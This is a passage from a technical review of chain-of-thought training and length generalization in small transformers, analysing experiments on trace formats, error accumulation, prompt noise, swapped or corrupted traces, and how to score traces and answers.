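Liang and colleagues tested how much this format matters by removing the remaining operations and the input string from each written step. They did this in the experiments where one operation never appears in longer training chains, and averaged the results over the five operations.

| Steps | Full record | Reduced record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
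| 5 | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| 7 | 85.4% | 67.6% |

The loss was small at lengths in the training data and large at seven steps, a length the data did not include. With the full record, the next operation is always at the front of the latest list. Without it, the model has to determine its position in the original list, and a method that works for five operations may not work for seven.

Because the researchers removed two things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the missing list. The results also varied a lot between runs. For the model trained on Substitute only by itself, accuracy at seven steps averaged 61 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

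### Trace formats and longer problems

Earlier work also found that the form of the trace matters. Kraus and colleagues review studies from 2022 onward in which accuracy fell sharply on longer algorithmic, logical and planning problems, even when models wrote out their steps. Other studies in their review got better results with padding, more structured traces or index hints, which are labels that mark corresponding places in the input and the trace.

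Their theory predicts that copying arbitrary text and finding the most recent of several records about the same thing are both hard to extend to longer traces. For copying, they propose signpost tokens, which are unique labels attached to each position in the input and repeated in the trace, so the model can find an item by matching labels instead of counting. For the second problem, they propose value-change records, which state both the old value and the new one, as in "0 to 1". The model can then work out the current value by comparing how often each change has occurred, without finding the latest record.

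Counting can also replace searching in a simple problem such as deciding whether 1101 contains an odd number of 1s. The trace alternates between "even" and "odd" tokens, starting with "even", and stops when it has one more token than the input has 1s. At each step, the model only has to compare these two counts. For 1101, the trace is even, odd, even, odd, so the answer is odd.

Kraus and colleagues trained 25-million-parameter transformers on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. With this trace, models handled the odd-or-even problem at twice the training length, while a more ordinary trace failed. On a harder problem, tracking the order of five objects through repeated rearrangements, signposts let models handle 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results further. The researchers reported the best three runs, chosen using validation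 data that included longer problems, so typical runs may do worse.

The structure of the problem matters even when the trace format stays the same. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies one-layer transformers that track a state through a series of actions. In one task, each action turns a dial with six positions, so exactly one action leads from any given position to any other. In the other, each action rearranges five objects and the model tracks one of them. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the object in second place to fourth place.

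In both the proof and the experiments, the model handles longer problems much better on the dial than on the harder task, where many actions have the same effect. On the harder task, the model's attention spreads to irrelevant parts of the text, and it can only handle problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues then had the model write traces for problems twice as long and trained it on those traces. After they repeated this several times, the model performed as well on the harder task as on the dial.

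Another approach is to avoid long traces. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that large extensions in length are still hard to achieve reliably. In the paper, a model solves Sudoku puzzles in segments and summarizes its progress between them. Each segment is about as long as those in training, but the total amount of reasoning grows by orders of magnitude.

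Writing out steps can even make models generalize worse to longer problems. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces a set of 23 million logical statements with proofs. Existing models were fine-tuned on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements that needed longer ones. Models that wrote a proof before answering "true" or "false" usually beat models that answered directly on sets with many different statements and fairly short proofs. On narrow sets with long proofs, the models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points.

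One reason is that the models writing proofs often failed to finish them. A model that answers directly always gives an answer and can be right by guessing, which is nearly impossible in Atom-Task because the answer is a string. Atom-Task's nine steps are also few compared with the longest proofs. The two results are therefore compatible, since writing out the steps makes each one easier, but a long enough trace can fail in new ways, such as being left unfinished.

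### How errors accumulate

In the simplest account of a long chain, every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting all t steps right is then pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how small gains in accuracy per step compound. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps, and raising the accuracy to 99.9 percent increases that to about 693 steps.

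Atom-Task does not follow this formula. With one-step training, the model got 91.8 percent of three-step chains right, so p should be the cube root of 0.918, or about 0.972. A nine-step chain is three times as long, so its predicted accuracy is 0.918³, or 77 percent, but the observed accuracy was 22 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the other lengths.

| Steps | One-step training, predicted | Observed | Three-step training, predicted | Observed |
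|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 63% | 99% | 96% |
| 7 | 82% | 36% | 98% | 89% |
| 9 | 77% | 22% | 98% | 79% |

Differences in difficulty between chains would not explain the gap. Suppose half of the three-step chains were certain to succeed and the other half had an 83.6 percent chance of success, for the same overall average of 91.8 percent. If each half kept its error rate per step, accuracy at nine steps would be 79 percent, slightly higher than the simple prediction.

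The error rate per step must therefore be higher in longer chains, and the length of the list of operations is a likely cause. After one-step training, the model has never seen a list with more than one operation, but a nine-step chain starts with nine. The first steps may be the hardest, so the errors need not come from a gradual decline along the chain.

Sinha and colleagues found a different cause, which is that a model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. In their task, the model keeps a running total by looking up a word's number in a table at each turn and adding it. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best one had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the history to control how many of the earlier totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history,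 and it fell further as they added errors. The added errors did not have this effect on models trained to reason at length before answering.

The simple formula can also underestimate success rates. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long series of dependent calls to software services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of the individual segments, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35 percent of the series of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7 percent. Part of the difference comes from the grading, since a long series doesn't have to pass every check applied to its segments individually, but *APIFlow-Bench* attributes some of it to real competence.

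*LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles are concentrated on a few hard steps, even when the prompt supplies the solution strategy. In such cases, the average error rate per step is a poor predictor of how far a model will get, because the outcome depends on how many hard steps the problem contains.

### One predictor, used again at each step

The theory of Liang and colleagues needs neither independence nor a constant error rate. It treats a chain of thought as one predictor applied T times. At step i, the predictor reads the current state, writes k tokens, and adds them to the state for the next step. Their first theorem limits the risk of the whole chain, meaning the expected loss on its final answer:

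R_final ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here Rᵢ is the risk at step i when all the earlier steps are correct, and B is again the largest possible loss.

The proof relies on the fact that a wrong final answer requires a first wrong step, which the model starts from a correct state. To write a wrong token in that step, the model must give the correct token a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that token is at least log 2. Averaged over the step's k tokens, the loss is at least (log 2)/k. A small risk at each step therefore limits how often a first mistake can occur. For example, if each of nine steps has a risk of 0.001 and writes two tokens, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 9 × 0.001 × 2 / log 2, or about 2.6 percent.

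The same reasoning gives a minimum average error rate per step for Atom-Task. After one-step training, the model failed on 77.7 percent of nine-step chains. The chance that a chain fails is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step when the state before that step is correct. Those nine chances must therefore average at least 8.6 percent (77.7/9), about three times the 2.8 percent implied by the three-step score.

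A second theorem covers the error from having limited training examples. With T steps and n examples for each step, analyzing the steps separately gives a total error that grows like T/√n. Because the same predictor handles every step, Liang and colleagues can pool the examples, so the total grows only like √(T/n). For nine steps and 500 examples per step, the two expressions are about 0.40 and 0.13, leaving out constants. The researchers also construct a task in which this rate can't be improved.

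The slower growth applies only if n stays the same as chains get longer. If the total number of examples is fixed, quadrupling the number of steps leaves a quarter as many examples for each step, and √(T/n) becomes four times as large. The sum of the step risks can still grow in proportion to T.

The theorems assume that the examples are independent, that each state contains everything the next step needs, and that the model always chooses its most probable token. Most importantly, they assume that the training data includes examples of every step the long chain requires. The theory therefore explains how a model can solve a new combination of familiar steps, but not why a model trained on lists of three operations can handle a list of nine.

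### What a finite test can show

Even a perfect score at nine steps would not show whether a model can handle ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, July 2026) argues more broadly that no finite test can show that a model has learned a rule. Wei assumes that a rule for combining parts has no maximum depth, so a model has learned the rule only if it is right at every depth.

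Wei then compares two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, gates that can take majority votes, and a number of gates that grows moderately with the input size. NC¹ contains problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers grows slowly with the input size, including evaluating nested logical formulas of any depth. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but this is unproven. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of tokens and standard positional encodings, their guarantee of generalization to greater lengths covers only problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought.

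If both statements hold, a model trained this way must eventually fail on nested formulas. It could still pass any given test, because TC⁰ circuits can store the answers to any finite list of questions. Wei calls the function the model learns a "mirage" of the rule.

The impossibility result depends on more than the conjecture about NC¹. Kraus and colleagues' theorem applies to an idealized learner and implies that it fails at some length beyond those in training, which might be far more than twice the training length. They also prove that the limit disappears if the number of signpost tokens can grow with the problem. Wei replies that learning with an unlimited set of tokens no longer counts as learning from finite means. But every model has a maximum text length in practice, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a finite set of signposts is enough to cover it.

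The result also doesn't apply to DataAlchemy's main task. Wei's proof uses operations that combine two or more inputs, which produce branching structures, while DataAlchemy's operations take one input and form simple chains. Some chains are just as hard, including the rearrangements of five objects. But the order in which ROT-13 and the cyclic shift are applied doesn't matter, so the result depends only on how often each occurs, which TC⁰ circuits can count. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a transformer learning DataAlchemy's rule for chains of any length.

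The point about finite tests is correct without any of this theory, but it applies to any system we can judge only by its answers, including a person. We can still learn a lot from such tests. If a model makes no errors on 500 random chains of a given length, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate at that length is below 0.6 percent. If those chains were absent from training, the model cannot have memorized their answers, so a stored table could describe its behavior but would not explain well how it learned.

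Finite tests can also prove that a model has not reliably learned a rule. After training on three- and five-step chains, the Atom-Task model made no errors on three-step chains but failed on about a tenth of nine-step chains.

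## What happens when the format of the question or the steps changes?

Small random changes to the prompt make DataAlchemy's models fail, but many of these changes also alter the question or leave it without a correct answer. Changing the steps in the training data has less predictable effects. Some models solve mazes just as well after training on traces from other mazes, but models trained on arithmetic with traces from other problems do little better on long problems than if they always answered zero.

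### Four ways to add noise

Zhao and colleagues changed each token in in-distribution prompts with a set probability, which they varied from 5 to 30 percent in steps of 5. They tested four kinds of change. Insertion puts a noise token, which never occurred in training, before the original token. Deletion removes the original token, and modification replaces it with a noise token. The hybrid combines all three.

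Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Insertion usually did more damage than deletion or modification. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar token, but modification uses the same token and did less damage. A more likely reason is that insertion also moves everything after it one place along, and these models seem to tie what they write to fixed positions.

Changes to the letters and operation labels lowered accuracy, while changes to other tokens rarely did. This is only weak evidence that the models rely on surface patterns, because the answer depends on the letters and labels, and a model that had learned the task properly would show the same difference.

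Zhao and colleagues also tested two existing models after fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts that would remain unchanged if the noise affected each of seven tokens independently (four letters, two labels and the trace marker).

| Noise level | LLaMA3-8B, exact match | Qwen3-14B, exact match | Seven-token prompts left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
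| 5% | 32.3% | 10.0% | 69.8% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 5.1% | 47.8% |
| 15% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 32.1% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 21.0% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 8.2% |

Both models got every unaltered prompt right, so they should score at least the intact share in the last column, but they score far below it at every noise level. The noise must have affected more than seven places, or the researchers applied it in some other way. These models may split a label such as [F1] into several tokens. Even so, at 5 percent noise, a prompt would need about 22 tokens for the intact share to fall to LLaMA's score and about 45 for it to fall to Qwen's. The table therefore can't show how well either model handles a single small change.

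Zhao and colleagues describe LLaMA as apparently more sensitive than Qwen at low noise, although its exact-match score at 5 percent noise is three times Qwen's. The description reflects how far off LLaMA's wrong outputs are. Its average edit distance from the correct output is 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Qwen.

### Does the altered prompt still have an answer?

The examples below start from the prompt A P P L [F2] [F2], whose answer after two shifts is PLAP. An asterisk stands for the noise token.

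| Change | Altered prompt | Answer to the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a noise token | A P * P L [F2] [F2] | PLAP if the noise is ignored, *PLAP if it counts as a letter |
| Delete a letter | A P L [F2] [F2] | LAP |
| Delete an operation | A P P L [F2] | PPLA |
| Replace a letter | A * P L [F2] [F2] | PLA* |
| Replace an operation | A P P L * [F2] | None |

Zhao and colleagues give no general rule for whether the original answer or the recalculated one counts as correct after noise changes a prompt. In the one failure they work through, they deleted a label from a two-label prompt, leaving A A A T [F1], and recalculated the answer as NNNG, but the model wrote NGNGY. This example in effect tests whether the model can handle a different number of steps, and DataAlchemy's models fail that test even without noise.

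Deleting a letter turns the problem into a test of string length, which these models also fail. If the original answer still counted as correct, the problem would be unanswerable, because deleting one letter from any of 101 different four-letter strings can leave APL.

A shift still works when a noise token replaces a letter, because it can move the token like any other symbol. But ROT-13 has no output for a noise token, so a prompt containing [F1], the label for ROT-13, would have no correct answer. When a noise token replaces a label, no learner could know what to do, as with the unseen operation in the task experiments.

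Insertion is the fairest of the four changes because it removes nothing, and a person would probably ignore the noise and answer PLAP. The large drop after insertion is therefore the best evidence of brittleness in this experiment. That evidence would be stronger if the model had been trained to ignore some noise tokens and then tested with different ones.

### Changes that keep the meaning

A cleaner test changes the names or wording but not the problem or its answer. The best-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, which turned school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that accuracy varied widely between versions of the same problem and dropped sharply when the prompt included an irrelevant clause.

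*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on synthetic logic problems with invented words as terms. Replacing these words with new invented ones made little difference to accuracy, but replacing them with symbols such as "x2435" lowered it significantly. On the problems with symbols, the largest model got 57.8 percent right with baseline training and 86.9 percent with meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones.

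The models should not have failed here, because a new name changes neither the logic nor the correct answer. They had learned to handle unfamiliar names of a familiar kind, but not names of every kind. The 29-point gap between the two training methods also shows that sensitivity to format depends a lot on how a model is trained.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Researchers can also keep the questions and answers intact and change the traces in the training data. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm.

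A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5), the cell (1,4) has g = 1 and h = 2, for a total of 3. Each entry in the trace records that the search has added a cell to the list or finished with it, along with the cell's g and h.

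The researchers then made a swapped version of the training data, which kept the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths but gave each maze the trace of another one. A swapped trace has the right form but describes a different maze's walls, start and goal. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved, with columns named after the methods that generated the mazes. The first three methods produce mazes without loops, and the last two allow loops.

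| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

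After training on Wilson mazes, the model with swapped traces did about as well as the one with correct traces on mazes without loops, and far better than the one without traces. After training on random walls, the model with swapped traces did better than the one with correct traces on every type of maze, and a second pair of models with different starting parameters gave the same result. No model was trained on random walls without traces, so we can't tell whether the swapped traces helped or the correct ones did harm.

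In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces but recovered when they swapped all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. *Position* (2025), by Kambhampati and several of the same researchers, likewise suggests that the benefit may come from "a consistent pattern in the training data".

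Consistency alone does not explain how a trace from another maze could raise accuracy from 10 to 83 percent. Writing any long trace may give the model more computation before it answers, or learning to predict the traces may teach it general facts about grids, such as which cells are adjacent. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The benefit of swapped traces disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes:

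| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones. But the model trained without traces did better than the one trained with swapped traces on four of the five types, and only correct traces brought a large improvement on depth-first mazes. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's original training may have included mazes, which would explain why it needed so little help.

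### Swapped and shuffled traces in arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar test on iGSM, a synthetic set of school-style word problems. A program generates the quantities and the dependencies between them, and all arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23 operations.

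| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

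A model that always answered zero would score about 15 percent, because any product that includes a zero is zero. The swapped model's 82 percent in the first column comes mostly from short problems, and the model without traces scored higher. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped model got 20 percent right, compared with 99 percent for the model trained on correct traces.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those for mazes because the new mazes changed only the layout of a fixed grid, while longer arithmetic problems require more steps in sequence. The form of the answer may matter too. The model writes a path one move at a time, so it can work step by step in the answer even if its trace is useless, but it can't do this in iGSM, where the answer is a single number.

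In the shuffled traces, the tokens of the opening sentences are in random order and the rest is intact. A model trained with 10 percent of the sentences shuffled matched the one trained on correct traces, although none of the traces it wrote passed a validity check. But most of each trace was still readable, and the first step never depends on an earlier result, so the model may not need to write it out properly. With 30 percent shuffled, the model still got 75 percent of the 15-operation problems right, three times the score without a trace, so an invalid trace can contain a lot of useful content.

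Puduppully and colleagues also left the text of a problem unchanged and asked for a different quantity. In training, questions had always been about the last quantity in the chain. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces included an unnecessary quantity rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. On problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Most of the extra steps led toward the answer to the original question, so the models were partly repeating a pattern from training. Even so, more than 90 percent of the traces for correct answers contained only steps that the new question required.

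### Traces with mistakes

Unlike a swapped trace, which is useless for solving the problem, a trace with a mistake can teach a model to solve it wrongly. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) added realistic errors to GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying where the problem requires division, and carried each error through the later steps. They fine-tuned an existing model, OLMo-2-1B, on 361 versions of the data. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100 percent, average accuracy fell from 43.6 to 13.8 percent, where a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

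This is a useful counterexample to the claim that wrong traces do no harm, but the average combines three kinds of corruption: a wrong trace with a wrong answer, a wrong trace with the right answer, and a correct trace with a wrong answer. Two of the three kinds taught the model wrong final answers, so the average doesn't show how much of the decline came from the steps.

*Shape of Thought*, by Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), reports the opposite effect on existing models, though with less control over the errors. The researchers had stronger models generate solutions, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned smaller models on each set. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 23 percent after training on generated solutions, compared with 17 and 19 percent after training on correct human-written ones. Training on solutions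 with wrong final answers could also give better results than training on the human-written ones.

The human-written solutions were a weak baseline, because the models had already scored the same 17 and 19 percent before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 16 to 21 percent after training on solutions with wrong answers, and 34 to 38 percent after training on solutions with right ones.

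Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why the wrong solutions helped. The first is that the generated text is closer to what the smaller model would write itself. In support, they found that having a model paraphrase the human-written solutions improved the results. The second is that a solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps. One mistake at the end is enough to put an otherwise sound solution in the wrong set, so the experiment does not test meaningless traces.

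### Do models use the meaning of their steps?

The maze results show that a model can benefit from writing traces whose content is irrelevant to the problem. They don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. Swapped traces never help to predict the answer, so a model trained on them is likely to learn to ignore them. A model trained on correct traces can learn to rely on them, and the arithmetic results suggest that models do so when a problem is too long to solve without intermediate results.

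A more direct test is to change a step after training and see whether the answer changes to match. Some of DataAlchemy's failed chains provide this test by accident. When one model wrote AACE instead of the correct intermediate string, it answered NNPR, the correct rotation of AACE, so it seems to have used the letters it had written. But in the new-composition test, the model did not follow the operation label it had just written.

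## How should worked steps and answers be scored, and after how much training?

Researchers should score the worked steps, the answer and the full chain separately, because a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a model that gets every step wrong from one that makes an error only at the end. They should also measure out-of-distribution accuracy at several points in training and over several training runs, because models with equal scores on familiar problems can differ by tens of percentage points on new ones.

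### Three scores for one wrong output

In DataAlchemy's new-composition test, the correct chain for A P P L [F2] [F2] is the intermediate result PPLA, the remaining label [F2], the answer marker and the final answer PLAP. The model typically gets everything right except the final answer, which it writes as CCYN.

Exact match gives this output 0, because some of its tokens are wrong. Edit distance gives 0.14, where 0 is perfect, because correcting the output means replacing four of its 29 characters. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives 0.68, where 1 is perfect. It is based on how many runs of one to four consecutive tokens in the output also occur in the correct text:

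| Length of run | Runs in the output | Also in the correct chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| 2 tokens | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| 3 tokens | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| 4 tokens | 11 | 7 | 64% |

The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Here, [F2] and the answer marker each count as three tokens because common BLEU software separates brackets from words.

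Zhao and colleagues report an average BLEU of 0.69 on the new-composition test, where only 0.01 percent of chains are correct. Almost all of that score comes from the trace and the fixed markers.

BLEU falls to 0.45 in the partly unseen test and 0.29 in the unseen one. As with edit distance, a model that copied its training sequence in all three tests would get about the same scores. Some of the credit in the unseen test is accidental, because the correct answer is the original string and the model's shifted copies of it contain some of the same letter pairs.

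Partial-credit scores can also hide differences between models. After fine-tuning, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52 percent of new-composition chains right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 percent, yet both had a BLEU of 0.61. Qwen3-14B even had the better (lower) edit distance, 0.17 against 0.23.

BLEU is especially unsuitable for short answers. In the string-length tests, the answers to two- and three-letter problems have a BLEU of exactly 0, but even correct answers would score 0 because they are too short to contain a run of four letters.

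Exact match avoids these problems, but it gives nearly the same score to the new-composition model, which wrote every trace correctly, and the unseen model, which got both strings wrong. It also penalizes long outputs more, because one wrong token fails the whole output. Researchers can keep exact match as the test of success and also report the position of the first error, which shows how far the model got.

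### When the trace and the answer disagree

Puduppully and colleagues scored traces and answers separately on iGSM's synthetic arithmetic problems. Their scoring program checks each step against the quantities it should depend on. Their main model trained only on correct traces for problems with up to 15 operations.

| Trace | Answer | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
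| Valid | Right | 98.3% | 77.0% | 39.7% |
| Invalid | Right | 0.5% | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| Valid | Wrong | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Invalid | Wrong | 0.7% | 13.5% | 39.3% |

At 23 operations, the model's accuracy is 58 percent if only the answer counts and 40 percent if the trace must also be valid. Almost a third of its right answers follow an invalid trace.

A right answer after an invalid trace may mean that the model reached it another way, but it can also be a coincidence, as with DataAlchemy's commuting operations. Of the 750 such cases at 23 operations, 234 involved a step that used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. In another 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero, which removed the error. Such accidents are common because iGSM arithmetic uses only 23 numbers. In both groups, the answer may well have come from the written steps. Another 352 traces were too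 malformed for the program to read, and their answers are harder to explain.

A valid trace with a wrong answer suggests the model failed at the last step, as in the new-composition test. On iGSM it can also mean the program missed an error, because it checks which quantities a step uses but not whether the model should have added or multiplied them.

If the worked steps and the answer are both wrong, the scorer should next check whether the answer follows from the steps. A model that makes one early mistake and then works correctly from it has a different problem from a model that gives an answer unsupported by its own steps.

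In question answering, too, traces and answers often differ in correctness. *Position* describes an experiment in which Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on correct traces often gave correct answers after incorrect traces. Puduppully and colleagues report that, in the same work, correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of test problems.

### Known facts, new questions

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) tracked trace, answer and full-chain accuracy throughout training. They generated a knowledge base of 1,000 entities. For three of their four tasks, each entity has numerical attributes, such as height. For the fourth, relations connect the entities, such as "works at" between a person and a company.

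The training data contained every individual fact about all 1,000 entities, but multi-step questions about only 900 of them. The test consisted of multi-step questions about the other 100. The model had seen every fact it needed and had practiced the same kind of question on other entities, so the training data determined the answers.

In the comparison task, the model must identify which of several entities has the highest or lowest value, and the trace lists their values. In sorting, it must put the entities in order of value. In composition, it must follow a series of relations, for example from Alice to her employer and then to the city where the employer is headquartered, with the employer as the trace. In intersection, it must find the one entity that meets several conditions, and the trace lists all the entities that meet each condition separately.

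The researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch, with and without traces, for up to 200,000 steps. The table shows accuracy on held-out entities. Every model in the table reached 100 percent accuracy on familiar entities.

| Task | Size | Direct model, answer | Step-by-step model, answer | Step-by-step model, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3 entities | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sorting | 3 entities | 18% | 92% | 99% |
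| Sorting | 4 entities | 4% | 83% | 98% |
| Composition | 2 relations | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Intersection | 2 conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |
| Intersection | 3 conditions | 0% | 7% | 84% |

The sorting answers get partial credit for each entity in the right place. A random ordering of the three named entities would score 33 percent on average, so the direct model's 18 percent implies that it often wrote entities that weren't in the question.

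Writing steps helps most on composition. Once the model has written the employer, it only needs to recall one more fact it has already seen. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought expands what a transformer can solve. But the direct model's score of 0 doesn't prove that it was incapable of solving the task, because in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* a direct model learned to combine separately learned facts after a change to its training data.

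Intersection shows why the answer needs its own score. When the trace contained only the lists, the model got 100 percent of the traces right but only 1 percent of the answers, even though the only remaining step was to find the entity that appeared in every list. Pengmei and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of comparing several sets. (The 93 percent in the table is for a version that adds a count after the lists.)

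The training data may also be partly responsible. Attribute values in this task range from 0 to 50, so if they are evenly spread, each list has about 20 entities, and a random pick from a list would be right about 5 percent of the time. A score of 1 percent suggests that something made the model less likely than chance to choose the right entity. In training, the answer was always one of the 900 familiar entities, so the model may have learned to favor them. The model still succeeded on the other tasks, but there it could copy the answer from the question or recall it as a fact. Testing new pairs of conditions whose answers are familiar entities would separate the two explanations.

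### How the result depends on when training stops

Some models get new problems right only long after they have mastered their training data, a delay known as grokking. Pengmei and colleagues fitted this rise with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k × (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

Here t is the number of training steps, L is the final accuracy, t₀ is the step at which accuracy reaches half of L, and k sets how steep the rise is. The next table uses their fitted values for the task of finding the largest of five values, in the setting with the most multi-step training data.

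| Training steps | Direct model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 24% |
| 50,000 | 20% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 54% | 89% |
| 200,000 | 84% | 90% |

Writing out the reasoning steps makes a very large difference after 50,000 training steps but a small one after 200,000. The direct model has the higher fitted final level, at 98 percent against 90 percent for the step-by-step model, although Pengmei and colleagues state that step-by-step models had the higher level in every condition.

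The fitted final levels are less reliable than the measured accuracies. One is 105 percent, which is impossible. For sorting five entities with the least multi-step data, the fitted level is 74 percent, but t₀ is 200,000 steps, so the model was only halfway to that level when training ended.

More multi-step data made accuracy rise sooner. When the researchers increased the ratio of multi-step examples to single facts from 3.6 to 12.6, t₀ for sorting three entities fell from 86,000 training steps to 55,000. They compare a chain of thought to a chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction by lowering its energy barrier. The comparison describes the curves well, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning steps help, because the researchers didn't measure the barrier separately.

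Longer training does not always make much difference. When Puduppully and colleagues doubled training from 100,000 to 200,000 steps, accuracy at 23 operations rose only from 58.0 to 58.5 percent.

Training length also probably doesn't explain why DataAlchemy's models failed on new combinations while those of Pruthi and colleagues succeeded, since both were trained on a similar number of examples. DataAlchemy's models made ten passes over every four-letter string for each of three sequences, or about 14 million examples. Those of Pruthi and colleagues made 100 to 200 passes over 100,000 examples, or 10 to 20 million. DataAlchemy's models might still improve with much longer training, but the published score on new combinations comes from a single stopping point.

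### Right answers before right traces

Early in training, Pengmei and colleagues' step-by-step models often gave right answers after wrong traces. The gap between answer accuracy and full-chain accuracy started near zero, widened as the models began to get answers right, and closed later as the traces became more accurate. It was larger and lasted longer on harder problems. The researchers conclude that the models found shortcuts to the answer before they learned to follow the steps, and that stopping training too early could leave a model in this phase.

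Shortcuts may cause the gap, but the scoring could also produce some of it. A model that has only learned to name one of the three entities in a comparison question will be right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. A trace can also contain a small error that doesn't change the answer. If the heights are 65, 72 and 68, writing 66 for the first still leaves 72 as the largest. In sorting, partial credit adds to the gap because a partly correct order raises answer accuracy but counts as a failure for the full chain.

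Changing a value in the traces of models saved from this phase would show whether their answers depend on those traces.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in training. Researchers often choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples from the training distribution, but that loss can be a poor guide to performance on new problems.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for 50 passes on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum within the first few passes and then rose, while success on harder, unfamiliar tasks could keep improving much later. Some late checkpoints were suddenly much worse, so it is risky to choose either the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the last one.

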